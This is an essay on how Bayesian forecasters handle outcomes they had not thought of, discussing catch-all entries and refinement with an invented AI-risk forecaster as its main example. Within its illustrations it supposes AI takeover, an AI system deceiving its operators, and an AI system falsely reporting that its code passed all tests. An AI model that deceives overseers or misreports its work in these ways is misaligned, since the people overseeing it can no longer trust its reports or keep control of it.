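# Assigning probabilities to AI outcomes when some outcomes have not been thought of

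## What it means for the list of possible outcomes to be incomplete

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often state their views as probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by some date. Anyone who gives one outcome 10 per cent must divide the other 90 per cent among the remaining outcomes, which assumes a list of what could happen. For a roll of a die, the list has six entries and is complete, but nobody has a complete list of the ways advanced AI could turn out. The outcome that happens may be one that no forecaster had listed.

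Philosophers and economists have worked on this general problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief, has rules for assigning probabilities to a list of possibilities and for revising them as evidence comes in. It has no rule for what to do when someone first thinks of a possibility that was missing from the list. Philosophers call this event awareness growth. The difficulty it raises is known as the problem of awareness growth or, in the philosophy of science, the problem of new theories.

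### Credences over a list

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* introduces the idea with the example of an Australian conservationist considering whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. If her credence that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.9, her credence that it will not should be 0.1. These two possibilities form a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true, and credences over a partition must add up to 1.

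The following example and its numbers are invented. A forecaster thinks that advanced AI will turn out in one of three ways.

| Outcome | What she means by it | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | AI progress stalls long before the systems could run an economy or a state | 0.3 |
| Managed transition | Very capable AI arrives and people stay in control of it | 0.5 |
| AI takeover | AI systems seize control from people | 0.2 |

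Takeover is the only catastrophe on her list, so her credence in catastrophe is also 0.2. The three outcomes are her partition, and they also make up her possibility space, the set of possibilities she spreads her credences over at a given time.

Three axioms of probability govern how the numbers must fit together:

- No credence is below 0.
- A proposition that is bound to be true has credence 1.
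- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences.

The forecaster assumes that one of her three outcomes must happen, so her credences in them must sum to 1, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 do. Her credence in a takeover is 0.2, so her credence that there will be no takeover must be 0.8. If one proposition entails another, she must not be more confident in the first than in the second.

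A person's credences at a given time are coherent if they satisfy these axioms. An argument for coherence that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 treats credences as betting prices. Suppose the conservationist had credence 0.9 that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.3 that it will not. She would think it fair to pay 90 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if the moth eats the cactus, and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if it doesn't. If she bought both, she would spend 120 dollars and collect 100 whatever the moth does. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person is safe from Dutch books if and only if her credences satisfy the axioms.

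Coherence is a weak requirement. As Romanovskiy (2022) points out in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, someone who is certain for no reason that a coin will land heads is perfectly coherent. A person can also be coherent over a list of possibilities that leaves out the true one. The second axiom gives credence 1 to whatever is bound to be true, and what seems bound to be true depends on which possibilities she is aware of. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson give credence 1 to the proposition that covers all the possibilities the person is aware of at that stage, so this proposition changes when her awareness does. The forecaster's three numbers are therefore coherent whether or not there is a fourth possible outcome.

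### Learning by elimination

The standard rule for learning is conditionalisation: the new credence in A equals the old credence in A given what was learned. "The credence in A given E" has an exact meaning, namely the credence that A and E are both true, divided by the credence in E:

new P(A) = P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

Suppose the forecaster learns that stagnation is false, because enormously capable AI systems have arrived. Her credence in "managed transition or takeover" was 0.7, so her credence in a managed transition rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, about 0.71, and her credence in takeover rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.7, about 0.29. The ratio between the two is still 5 to 2. Steele and Stefánsson describe the rule as conservative because she becomes certain of what she learned without changing her credences conditional on it.

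Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, pictures the same operation using a rectangle of area 1, in which each possibility takes up an area equal to its credence. Learning cuts away the part that the evidence excludes and stretches the rest back to area 1. In her example, she starts with a credence of about 0.5 that her roommate went shopping. She then finds pears in the fridge, cuts away the whole "no pears" side, and ends up at about 0.8.

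Most evidence rules out none of the hypotheses but is more probable under some than others. Updating on such evidence uses likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose the forecaster reads a report that an AI system has deceived its operators. She judges that such a report had probability 0.2 if stagnation is coming, 0.4 if a managed transition is coming and 0.8 if a takeover is coming. She multiplies each likelihood by her old credence in that outcome (0.3, 0.5 and 0.2), which gives 0.06, 0.20 and 0.16, and divides each product by their sum, 0.42. Her new credences are about 0.14, 0.48 and 0.38, so her credence in takeover has nearly doubled. The update still removes some possibilities and rescales the rest, since the evidence excludes the part of each outcome in which no such report appears.

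### Why a new outcome is stuck at zero

A colleague then describes to the forecaster an outcome she had not thought of. Firms, ministries and courts hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for good local reasons, until people can no longer take back the power to make them. People lose control without any AI system seizing it. The forecaster agrees that this could happen, that it would be a catastrophe, and that none of her three outcomes covers it.

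Her old credences already add up to 1. If she leaves them unchanged, she must give the new outcome a credence of 0, because any positive number would push the total over 1 and violate the third axiom. Conditioning on new evidence could then never raise that credence above 0. Romanovskiy proves this in three steps. Let G be the new outcome and E any evidence with positive credence.

1. "G and E" entails G, so its credence can be no higher than the credence in G, which is 0.
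2. Credences are never negative, so the credence in "G and E" is exactly 0.
3. By conditionalisation the new credence in G is 0 divided by P(E), which is 0.

The proof holds whatever E is. The forecaster could watch humans lose control year by year, conditionalise correctly on everything she saw, and still give the outcome she was watching a credence of 0. Romanovskiy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Physicists who had spread all their confidence over the theories they knew would have had to give the new theory a credence of 0, and no observation could then have raised it.

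He also works through a more everyday case. Liudmila expects her partner to take her to an Indonesian, a Surinamese or an Italian restaurant, and gives each a credence of 1/3. Her flatmate then mentions overhearing talk of a Mexican one. Liudmila now thinks the Mexican restaurant is a live possibility, which contradicts a credence of 0. Strictly, the problem is worse, because before the flatmate spoke she had no credence in the Mexican restaurant at all, not even 0. The formula for conditionalisation needs an old credence to start from, so it can't be applied.

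Richard Jeffrey's extension of the rule (1965) covers evidence that leaves a person more confident of something without making her certain. Steele and Stefánsson note that it does not help here, because it too moves probability around inside a fixed space. Awareness growth changes the space. In terms of the rectangle, conditionalisation can remove area and rescale the rest, but it cannot add a region for an outcome that was never drawn.

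She will surely lower some of her old credences and give the difference to the new outcome. But conditionalisation gives her no reason to lower any of them and no guidance on how much to lower them, because she has learned nothing that counts under this rule as evidence against stagnation, managed transition or takeover.

### Unconceived possibilities and improbable ones

An unconceived possibility, one the forecaster has never thought of, has no probability for evidence to raise. This difficulty does not arise for a possibility the forecaster has considered and judged very unlikely, because evidence can raise any nonzero probability. Had the forecaster given gradual loss of control a probability of 0.01 beforehand, a single observation 100 times as probable under that outcome as under the others would have raised it to about 0.50.

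Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when importing coal looked to some like a reasonable alternative. The effect on the climate is now among the best reasons for choosing hydropower, but the decision-makers did not consider it at all, which is different from considering it and judging it improbable. Scientists had discovered the greenhouse effect in the previous century, so the case also shows that a possibility can be familiar to one person and unconceived by another. This is why a chance remark from a colleague can be enough to make someone aware of a possibility they had missed.

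Writers differ on what counts as being unaware of a possibility. Romanovskiy quotes the philosopher Richard Bradley, who counts three kinds of unawareness: never having come across a possibility, having forgotten it, and having deliberately put it out of consideration. Steele and Stefánsson use a similarly broad definition, on which a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A familiar risk that someone overlooks therefore counts as one she is unaware of. This definition suits a theory of decision-making, but it is too broad for judging how complete a list of AI outcomes is. A forecaster can look up a familiar outcome she has forgotten, but not one that nobody has thought of.

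### How a list can grow

A list can be incomplete in two ways, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with a cinema example. Your local cinema is showing a foreign film tonight, but you don't know which one. You have considered that it might be in French or German, and that it might be a thriller or a comedy. You might then realise that, because your French and German are poor, it also matters how difficult the film's language is. Or you might realise that the film could be a drama.

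| Your awareness | What you consider | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | French or German; thriller or comedy | 4 |
| After thinking of difficulty | The same four, each in difficult or easy language | 8 |
| After thinking of drama | French or German; thriller, comedy or drama | 6 |

Thinking of difficulty is a refinement, which is awareness growth that splits old possibilities into finer ones. "French thriller" becomes "French thriller in difficult language" and "French thriller in easy language". A refinement can split only some possibilities. If only French varied in difficulty, the two German possibilities would stay whole and there would be six in all. Thinking of drama is an expansion, which is awareness growth that adds a possibility incompatible with all those listed before. Your old list of genres was not a partition, though you thought it was. Awareness can grow in both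 ways at once.

When Liudmila learns that "Indonesian" covers both Balinese and Javanese cooking, she has no credence in either yet, but the axioms allow her to divide the 1/3 she gave "Indonesian" between them and keep all her old credences. In an expansion, such as adding the Mexican restaurant, she must lower at least one old credence if she gives the new option any credence.

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) divides awareness growth more finely, into three kinds. Its example is a wrapped present that the owner can tell is a book, and that might be a novel or a collection of poems. In orthogonal growth, the owner starts to wonder whether the book is a hardback or a paperback, which divides both old possibilities. In internal growth, the owner realizes that poems can be in verse or in prose, which divides only one of them. In lateral growth, the owner, who had never heard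 of short stories, discovers that the book could be a collection of those, a possibility incompatible with both old ones. Lateral growth corresponds to expansion, and the other two are kinds of refinement.

All three could happen to the AI forecaster. Asking whether the outcome will arrive before or after 2040 splits every entry on her list. Dividing takeover into takeover by one system and takeover by many systems acting together splits only that entry. Gradual loss of control is a lateral addition, because none of her entries, as she understands them, covers it.

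Whether a discovery splits an existing entry or adds a new one depends on how a person understands the entries on her list. Steele and Stefánsson remark in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the same discovery can do either. Their conservationist had not thought that the moth might become a pest and eat native plants. This discovery splits the entry "the moth eats the cactus" if she had left open what else the moth eats, but adds a new entry if she had tacitly assumed the moth was harmless. The forecaster's "managed transition" is ambiguous in the same way. She meant by it that people stay in control, but a forecaster who had meant only "very capable AI arrives and doesn't seize power" would already have included gradual loss of control in her 0.5. De Canson herself concludes that the threefold division looks natural at first but does not survive closer theoretical examination.

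### Where the problem comes from

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, recognized in 1954 that nobody can plan for every contingency at once. He said that people confine their attention to "small worlds", and admitted that he could not give precise criteria for choosing one. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony addressed the problem in scientific reasoning. The most obvious way to fix an incomplete list is to add an entry for "none of the listed possibilities is true", and de Canson credits Shimony with the term "catch-all" for this entry.

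In 1980, Clark Glymour raised new theories as a separate problem, along with the related problem of old evidence, which is how evidence scientists have had for years can support a newly invented theory. Aronowitz reports that Glymour foresaw the reply that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory", because an ideal Bayesian would have listed every possible theory from the start. Glymour answered that Bayesians want their theory to explain how good scientific argument works, and scientists do meet novel theories. Romanovskiy's version of the objection to this reply is that someone who already has every theory in view cannot become aware of new ones.

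John Earman returned to the problem in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), where he considered whether Bayesians could say that their rules apply only to routine research within an accepted framework, and lapse during scientific revolutions. He thought this conceded far too much. People constantly think of new possibilities, in conversations, idle speculation and even dreams, and if each one suspended the rules, the rules would hardly ever apply. Economists and computer scientists meanwhile developed their own literature on unawareness in decisions and games. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) contributed reverse Bayesianism, the proposal that awareness growth should leave the ratios between old credences unchanged.

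### Coherence at one time and coherence as the list grows

Coherence at each moment is easily confused with coherence over time. The first requires a person's credences to obey the probability axioms at each moment. Steele and Stefánsson treat this as non-negotiable at every stage of awareness, and the forecaster can easily meet it both before and after her colleague speaks. The second requires her credences after the list grows to stand in some reasonable relation to her credences before, and the axioms don't govern this. Suppose she now puts 0.3 on stagnation, 0.4 on managed transition, 0.2 on takeover and 0.1 on gradual loss of control. These sum to 1, so she is coherent. She would also be coherent if she put 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 on the same four outcomes. But her credence in catastrophe rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first case and stays at 0.2 in the second.

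In ordinary learning, conditionalisation links a person's earlier and later credences, but Bayesians disagree about how to read the rule. On the usual reading, it governs the actual change in her credences. Others find it odd that rationality should bind someone today to the opinions she held yesterday, so they read the rule as a constraint on her present plans for responding to evidence. Steele and Stefánsson observe that this planning reading fits awareness growth poorly, because nobody can plan for a particular possibility she has not yet conceived. At best, the forecaster could have planned for "something I haven't thought of turns up", without knowing what it would be or which of her three outcomes it would bear on.

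She now has four outcomes, but her three old credences already sum to 1. She has to decide how much credence to give gradual loss of control and which of the old credences to reduce. She also has to decide whether to raise her credence in catastrophe, which was 0.2 when takeover was the only route to it that she knew.

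## The view that a fixed list with an "everything else" entry is enough

The forecaster had no credence left for gradual loss of control because her three credences already added up to 1. Anyone who suspects that a list is incomplete can avoid this problem by adding a catch-all entry and giving it some credence from the start. The list is then sure to be a partition, since either one of the named outcomes happens or none of them does. Defenders of this view think a Bayesian needs nothing more, because the same possibility space can be kept permanently and each new idea only splits an existing entry.

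### How the entry works

Suppose the forecaster had reserved 0.10 for "other", cut each of her three credences by a tenth to make room, and thought that half of whatever fell under "other" would be catastrophic. Her credence in catastrophe would then be 0.18 for takeover plus 0.05 for "other", or 0.23. When her colleague described gradual loss of control, she would move 0.04 to it from the catastrophic half of "other", which already covered it.

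| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Managed transition | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| AI takeover | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gradual loss of control | (inside "other") | 0.04 |
| Other, catastrophic | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Other, not catastrophic | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Credence in catastrophe | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Her credences sum to 1 in both columns, so she is coherent before and after. She also keeps every credence she had, including the 0.10 that none of her original three outcomes will happen. She now assigns 0.04 of that 0.10 to a named outcome.

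The new outcome can also gain from evidence. Say she reads that a government cannot take back decisions it handed to AI systems, and she judges such a report five times as probable under gradual loss of control as under every other entry. Her credence in gradual loss of control rises from 0.04 to about 0.17. (The calculation assumes she knows how probable the report is under what remains of "other", which many philosophers doubt anyone can know.)

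Adding "other" to her three outcomes raised her credence in catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.23, because she guessed that half of the probability she gave "other" was for catastrophic outcomes, compared with a fifth for the named outcomes. If she had guessed a fifth for "other" too, the total would have stayed at 0.20, and if she had guessed nine-tenths, it would have risen to 0.27. So her total now depends on two guesses about outcomes she can't describe, namely how likely they are and what share of that probability is catastrophic.

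### Why de Canson thinks every Bayesian already has a catch-all

De Canson gives the most developed defence of the fixed list. Her position, which she calls orthodox Bayesianism, combines coherence, conditionalisation and a reading of the possibility space on which the whole space represents what is necessarily true. Philosophers disagree about the kind of necessity involved (logical, metaphysical, or whatever pure reason can settle), but her argument doesn't depend on which is right. Having a new idea doesn't change what is necessary, so the space can't grow.

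The catch-all then follows from the rule that anyone with a credence in a proposition must also have one in its negation. The forecaster has a credence in "stagnation, managed transition or takeover", so she must also have one in "none of these", which is the catch-all. The catch-all is a real possibility because the three outcomes don't cover every case.

De Canson contrasts this with the usual reason for including a catch-all, which is to leave room for ideas a person may have later. She finds that reason odd because it makes a description of what someone believes today depend on what might happen to her tomorrow. On her account, the catch-all belongs in the space of possibilities even if the person never thinks of anything new. It is also more ordinary than it looks. Somebody who considers that it might rain must also consider that it might not, and "no rain" covers the rest of the space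 just as "other" does. If we had started with "dry" instead, rain would be the catch-all.

### The charge that nobody can put a number on "other"

De Canson reports near-unanimity among earlier writers that catch-alls are defective. She reconstructs their reasoning, which she calls the defectiveness argument, in three premises:

1. Catch-alls are unintelligible. The person can't say what "other" amounts to, beyond the fact that it excludes everything on her list.
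2. Nobody has a principled way to assign a probability to an unintelligible proposition.
3. We should reject any project that relies on propositions to which nobody can assign a probability in a principled way.

If all three premises hold, we should reject any project that relies on catch-alls, including orthodox Bayesianism. De Canson traces the thought to the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, who wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. The second premise rests on the idea that people judge a hypothesis by how well it fits what they have observed. Physicists at the end of the nineteenth century could compare two classical theories with the data, but they could not do this for a theory that nobody had formulated.

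De Canson answers the second premise with two cases in which someone knows something useful about the catch-all without knowing what is in it. In the first, the owner of the wrapped book knows that the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, and so can be fairly sure that it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. In the second, a physicist has read Henri Poincaré on abandoned theories and expects today's theories to be abandoned too. He can be confident that the truth lies in some theory nobody has formulated yet. For him, the fact that nobody has formulated the theory is a reason to believe in it, given what has happened to the theories that people did formulate.

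She finds the other two premises no better. It is hard to say what makes a proposition unintelligible. If the test is whether someone can list every instance, "novel" fails too, because nobody can list every novel. If the test is whether someone would recognise an instance, "other" passes, because people would recognise a book that was neither a novel nor poetry. If the test is whether someone can give an example, "other" passes again, because "the nearest book to me that is neither" is an example. And someone with no training in physics who hears that the leading candidates are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands those terms no better than "other", though neither is a catch-all.

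As for the third premise, many ordinary propositions are just as hard to assess. If the owner has never discussed books with the friend, the owner can't tell whether a novel is more likely than poems. Excluding everything hard to assess would rule out much of what Bayesians use their theory for.

I think these replies succeed against the claim that catch-alls are always beyond judgement.

These examples are less help to the AI forecaster. The book's owner has evidence about the friend's taste, and the physicist has a record of failed theories, but this evidence only shows that "other" is more likely than the entries on the list. It gives them no reason to choose 0.10 over 0.05 or 0.20, and they don't have to estimate how much of that probability belongs to catastrophes. De Canson accepts that some propositions are harder to assess than others, and suggests exploring imprecise credences for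 catch-alls, which replace the single number with a set of numbers. The forecaster has little evidence about unlisted AI outcomes, so the probability she sets at 0.10 is one of the harder ones to assess.

### All awareness growth as splitting

If the catch-all is in the space anyway, and the probability axioms don't distinguish it from other propositions, then thinking of short stories is the same kind of event as thinking of prose poems. De Canson calls this the refinement view. The owner began with "novel", "poems" and "other". After hearing of short stories, the owner has "novel", "poems", "stories" and a narrower "other" that also excludes stories. "Stories" and the narrower "other" together make up the old "other", so the owner has refined the catch-all rather than expanded the space.

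She describes the change as a gain in discernment. The owner used to lump together every genre apart from the two on the list and can now tell short stories from the rest. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis, who took credences to range over possible worlds, can say that the worlds in which the book contains short stories were in the owner's possibility space from the beginning, but the owner couldn't tell them from the other worlds under "other".

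This makes it much easier to think about coherence over time. Every proposition the forecaster had before her colleague spoke is still there afterwards, so nobody needs to ask whether "managed transition" is the same proposition in the old and new spaces. De Canson notes that Steele and Stefánsson call this model "far more elegant", although they prefer a different one.

But de Canson separates the question of how to represent awareness growth from the question of which credences a person should have after it, and her view covers only the first. On her view, the forecaster's "other" entry splits in two. Neither her view nor the axioms require the forecaster to give gradual loss of control 0.04, or to keep the two parts at a combined 0.10. The total of 0.23 stays the same only if the forecaster adds a rule that merely thinking of a possibility changes no old credence. She might reasonably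 break that rule if she missed an outcome that her colleague found obvious and decided that 0.10 for "other" had been too low.

De Canson also considers a person who is convinced that the list is complete, as the forecaster was at the outset, and so has no "other" entry to split. She replies that this person has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one, and that this is an old problem for Bayesians. Their theory requires people to recognise every necessary truth, which nobody does. Philosophers have discussed this problem, known as logical omniscience, since Savage raised it in 1967. She concludes that awareness growth adds no new difficulty.

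That is a fair defence of orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that awareness growth in particular refutes it. But on de Canson's reading, the forecaster had already made a mistake. Her credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 satisfied the axioms over the three outcomes, but those outcomes did not cover every possibility. She has to correct this before she can refine anything, and the refinement view does not include a rule for correcting it. She could cut every credence by a tenth of its value, but taking the whole 0.10 from managed transition would be equally coherent.

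### Whether carving uses up the catch-all

In *Bayes or Bust?* Earman complained that repeatedly carving new outcomes out of the catch-all uses it up. "Other" had a probability of 0.10 before the colleague spoke and 0.06 afterwards. Suppose each later discovery takes 40 per cent of what remains in "other", as gradual loss of control did. The second new outcome gets 0.024, the fifth about 0.005 and the tenth about 0.0004. The tenth may be no less plausible than the first, but it starts with a hundredth of the probability because somebody thought of it later, and it needs far stronger evidence to reach the same probability.

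The probability set aside for unlisted catastrophic outcomes runs out sooner, because only 0.01 is left in the catastrophic half of "other." If the colleague came back the next day with another route to catastrophe that seemed to the forecaster as likely as gradual loss of control, she would have to take credence from something else to give it 0.04.

If 0.10 was the right initial credence for "other", it should shrink somewhat with each discovery, because fewer possibilities remain unlisted. But after ten discoveries, "other" would hold about 0.0006. Someone who has overlooked ten outcomes in a row has little reason to be 99.94 per cent confident that her list includes the outcome that will occur.

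Evidence can raise the probability of "other" again after it has shrunk. Suppose "other" has probability 0.06, and something happens that had probability 0.5 under "other" and 0.1 under each named outcome. Conditionalising on that event raises "other" to about 0.24. This calculation requires knowing how probable the event was under "other", though, and critics of the catch-all think that nobody knows this.

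Alternatively, the forecaster can treat the surprise itself as a reason to put "other" back up to 0.10. If she lowers all the named outcomes proportionally to make room, and still thinks half of "other" is catastrophic, her credence in catastrophe rises from 0.23 to 0.26. Her credences are coherent before and after, and the rise comes from increasing "other", not from splitting an entry. A fixed list therefore allows her either to hold her credence in catastrophe constant while "other" shrinks, or to keep "other" steady and let that credence change as she makes discoveries. A defender who wants the credence in catastrophe to stay at 0.23 needs a separate argument for that.

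### A narrower catch-all for people who expect surprises

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson consider the same model and reject it. Their example is a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat or keep renting. She has considered that the landlord might raise the rent or leave it unchanged, but not that he might sell. A catch-all such as "other ways in which the landlord affects my living arrangement" would have covered the sale.

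They object to the universal catch-all, which stands for every other way the world might be. They don't object to its vagueness, and they accept that sensible people often reason with very abstract propositions. They argue that to understand "everything else", a person needs some grasp of the whole from which she is subtracting her list, and she can't articulate part of that whole. They suspect that the whole may not even be a coherent notion.

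Steele and Stefánsson also reject a fallback in which the catch-all is only a modeller's device. The person never considers it, and the modeller includes it on her behalf with a credence of 0. They want to know how a person should reason from her own perspective, so a model that relies on what a wiser observer knows doesn't answer their question. The device would not help the forecaster either, because a newly recognised outcome takes its probability from the catch-all. If the catch-all is at 0, gradual loss of control would again be stuck at 0.

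De Canson's point about negation partly answers the objection to the universal catch-all. People can understand "it isn't raining" without considering every kind of weather, and the forecaster likewise understands "none of my three outcomes happens" well enough to bet on it. The objection is stronger against the claim that she must have had a catch-all entry when it had never crossed her mind.

Steele and Stefánsson allow a "subjective catch-all" for people who expect their awareness to grow, covering the possibilities they think they may have left out but cannot specify. Their main example is solar radiation management, a technique for limiting climate change whose proponents admit that nobody can yet predict its global effects. Many AI forecasters are in a similar position, and de Canson would also let them put "other" on the list. Steele and Stefánsson disagree with de Canson about people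 who expect no surprises. They want a theory that applies to these people without adding a catch-all, whereas de Canson thinks the catch-all belongs in their possibility space regardless.

Romanovskiy takes a position between the two. He argues that a person may include a catch-all, but that the arguments for always including one fail. He also argues that anyone who includes one should leave its credence indefinite, so he would accept the forecaster's catch-all but object to giving it a credence of 0.10.

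### Two catch-alls in use

People who estimate large risks do put numbers on catch-alls. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a total chance of about 1 in 6 that humanity's long-term potential will be destroyed within a hundred years. He gave unaligned AI about 1 in 10, nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, and "unforeseen" risks of human origin about 1 in 30. The unforeseen entry is a real catch-all, because he listed "other" human-made risks with known members, such as nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios, separately at about 1 in 50. It is about 33 times as large as his figure for nuclear war.

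Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the unforeseen entry could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. Almost four years after the book came out, he reviewed how four of the biggest risks had changed in *The Precipice Revisited*: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Unlike these four, an unforeseen risk has no name and no literature to review.

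His table also shows that it can be hard to tell where a catch-all begins. In discussing AI, Ord mentions a slow slide in which people hand more and more power to AI systems, much like the colleague's gradual loss of control. The table's only AI entry is "unaligned AI", and it is unclear whether its 1 in 10 includes the slow slide. If it does, someone who first worries about the slide after reading the table should split that entry. If it doesn't, the probability has to come from outside that entry.

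The other example concerns good outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for expecting catastrophe, set up Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market in which people bet play money on why things went well, if they do. "Okay" means that humanity gets at least 20 per cent of the best attainable value, and that people now alive do not die or suffer some other awful fate. Along with specific answers, the market has an open-ended one, that something wonderful happens which no listed option describes well. A note on that option reads, "the semantics of this option may change if other options are added".

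In the prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, the open-ended answer rose from 8 per cent when 559 people had traded to 16 per cent when 593 had. The leading specific answers had the same wording both times, so the doubling probably reflects trading more than any change in what the open-ended answer covered. The prices are weak evidence of what anyone believes, because one trader reported raising a different answer from 1 to 8 per cent by buying it, and another pointed out that nobody can collect winnings after dying.

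Yudkowsky also warned traders about a known bias, in which people give a category more probability when someone splits it into many subcategories and leaves the rival category whole. He had written about 15 stories of how things might turn out okay, and he did not want the number of stories to count in favour of an okay outcome. A fixed list guards against this bias if its user keeps the old credences unchanged, because the probability of each new story then has to come from an entry that already covered it.

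The note about changing semantics shows a practical difficulty with the refinement view. One trader suggested that a future AI might develop a new religion based on the golden rule and become a benevolent god. He thought the open-ended answer might cover this, but that the idea deserved its own category. If Yudkowsky added it, the old "something wonderful" would, in de Canson's terms, still exist as the combination of the new answer and the narrower open-ended answer. But on the market, the narrower answer would keep the old label, so anyone who had bought the open-ended answer at 16 per cent would own a bet on fewer outcomes than she had paid for.

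## The view that probabilities hold only among the outcomes already listed

Several philosophers think a forecaster should not put a number on "other", because she can say how much more probable one listed outcome is than another, but not how probable any outcome is outright. On this view, she may keep the ratios of 3 to 5 to 2 between stagnation, managed transition and takeover, but her 0.2 for takeover assumes that one of the three will happen. A reader of Ord's table who took this view would keep the comparison between unaligned AI and nuclear war, but strike out the entry for unforeseen risks and therefore the total.

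### Probabilities inside a boundary

Shimony proposed a way to calculate without the catch-all. In a passage that de Canson quotes, he wrote that each investigation sets up "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse" and that the probability axioms hold inside it. Physicists comparing two theories can make their credences in them sum to 1 for that comparison, without claiming that one must be true.

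Later writers describe Shimony's opinion of the catch-all differently. According to Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Shimony thought that because science is difficult, people should give fairly low credences to the theories scientists have proposed and a fairly high one to the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, cite him as proposing that people give it no numerical weight. Shimony may have meant that someone can call the catch-all probable without being able to say how probable.

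Bradley applies the idea of a boundary to a person's whole state of mind. He holds that a person has credences only in the possibilities within her "domain of awareness", and he calls this "only a slight tweak" to the Bayesian picture. Her domain is part of a larger set of every possibility that the person modelling her can conceive of, but she has no attitudes towards the rest of that set. Steele and Stefánsson's awareness contexts work in much the same way.

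Limiting probabilities to the listed outcomes can mean two things, which lead to different bets. Suppose a forecaster has listed three outcomes, including stagnation in AI progress, and a ticket pays 100 dollars if progress stagnates. On Steele and Stefánsson's account, a forecaster who expects no surprises is certain that one of the three will happen, so she thinks 30 dollars is a fair price. On Wenmackers and Romeijn's account, she only supposes for the time being that one of them will happen, so she would pay 30 dollars only if the seller promised a refund if none did.

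### Why "other" cancels out

Salmon wanted to use Bayesian reasoning to explain how scientists choose between rival theories. To calculate how probable a theory is after some evidence, he needed the likelihood of that evidence on every hypothesis, including the catch-all, which covers the theories nobody has thought of yet. Some of those theories would make the evidence certain, but that doesn't determine its likelihood on the catch-all as a whole. Salmon considered this likelihood intractable, and thought that trying to estimate it would mean trying to guess the future history of science. De Canson's summary extends his complaint to the catch-all's probability in general.

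His solution was to compare two listed theories, A and B, by dividing one new credence by the other:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) × P(E given A)] / [P(B) × P(E given B)]

Both new credences have the same divisor, the total probability of the evidence. The catch-all affects only that divisor, so it cancels.

An invented example illustrates the cancellation and its limits. An AI system has falsely reported that its code passed every test. An engineer considers two explanations, that training rewarded reports of success or that the instructions were ambiguous. He gives each a probability of 0.4 and leaves 0.2 for "other". After he clarifies the instructions, the system makes another false report. He judges that this had probability 0.5 under the training explanation and 0.1 under the ambiguity explanation. He has no idea how probable it was under "other", so he tries two values.

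| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | New credence if the likelihood on "other" is 0.1 | New credence if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded reports of success | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.476 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.095 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.077 | 0.429 |

The training explanation is 5 times as probable as the ambiguity explanation in both columns. But its credence is 0.77 in one column and 0.48 in the other, so the engineer can't say whether it is more likely than not. If he allows any likelihood for "other" from 0 to 1, that credence ranges from 0.45 to 0.83.

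More evidence doesn't necessarily narrow this range. Suppose he runs another test with the same result and the same two likelihoods. The ratio rises to 25 to 1, which favors the training explanation more strongly over the other listed explanation, but its outright probability can now lie anywhere from 0.33 to 0.96, a wider range than before.

Salmon accepted that his method gives only comparisons. He drew support from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that scientists always choose between rival theories rather than judging one in isolation. Salmon also uses the history of optics, which shows what a comparison can miss. In the early 1830s David Brewster pointed out that light passing through certain gases loses very precise colours, leaving dark lines in its spectrum. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory could explain this. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the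 catch-all was looking very strong at that point. A physicist who followed only the ratio between the two theories would not have noticed, because the ratio would have stayed the same if, for example, the dark lines had probability 0.001 under both.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn turn the comparison into a full procedure, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. They always include a catch-all hypothesis but never give it a definite number. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has an unknown prior τ, strictly between 0 and 1, and an unknown likelihood. The usual prior of each listed hypothesis is multiplied by (1 − τ). In the "silent" version, the catch-all has no prior or likelihood, not even symbolic ones, and every probability is conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true.

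Their example is a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five test positive. That result has a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and 0.00032 if it is careless. If she began with equal credences, her credence that the kitchen is careless is now about 0.9999997.

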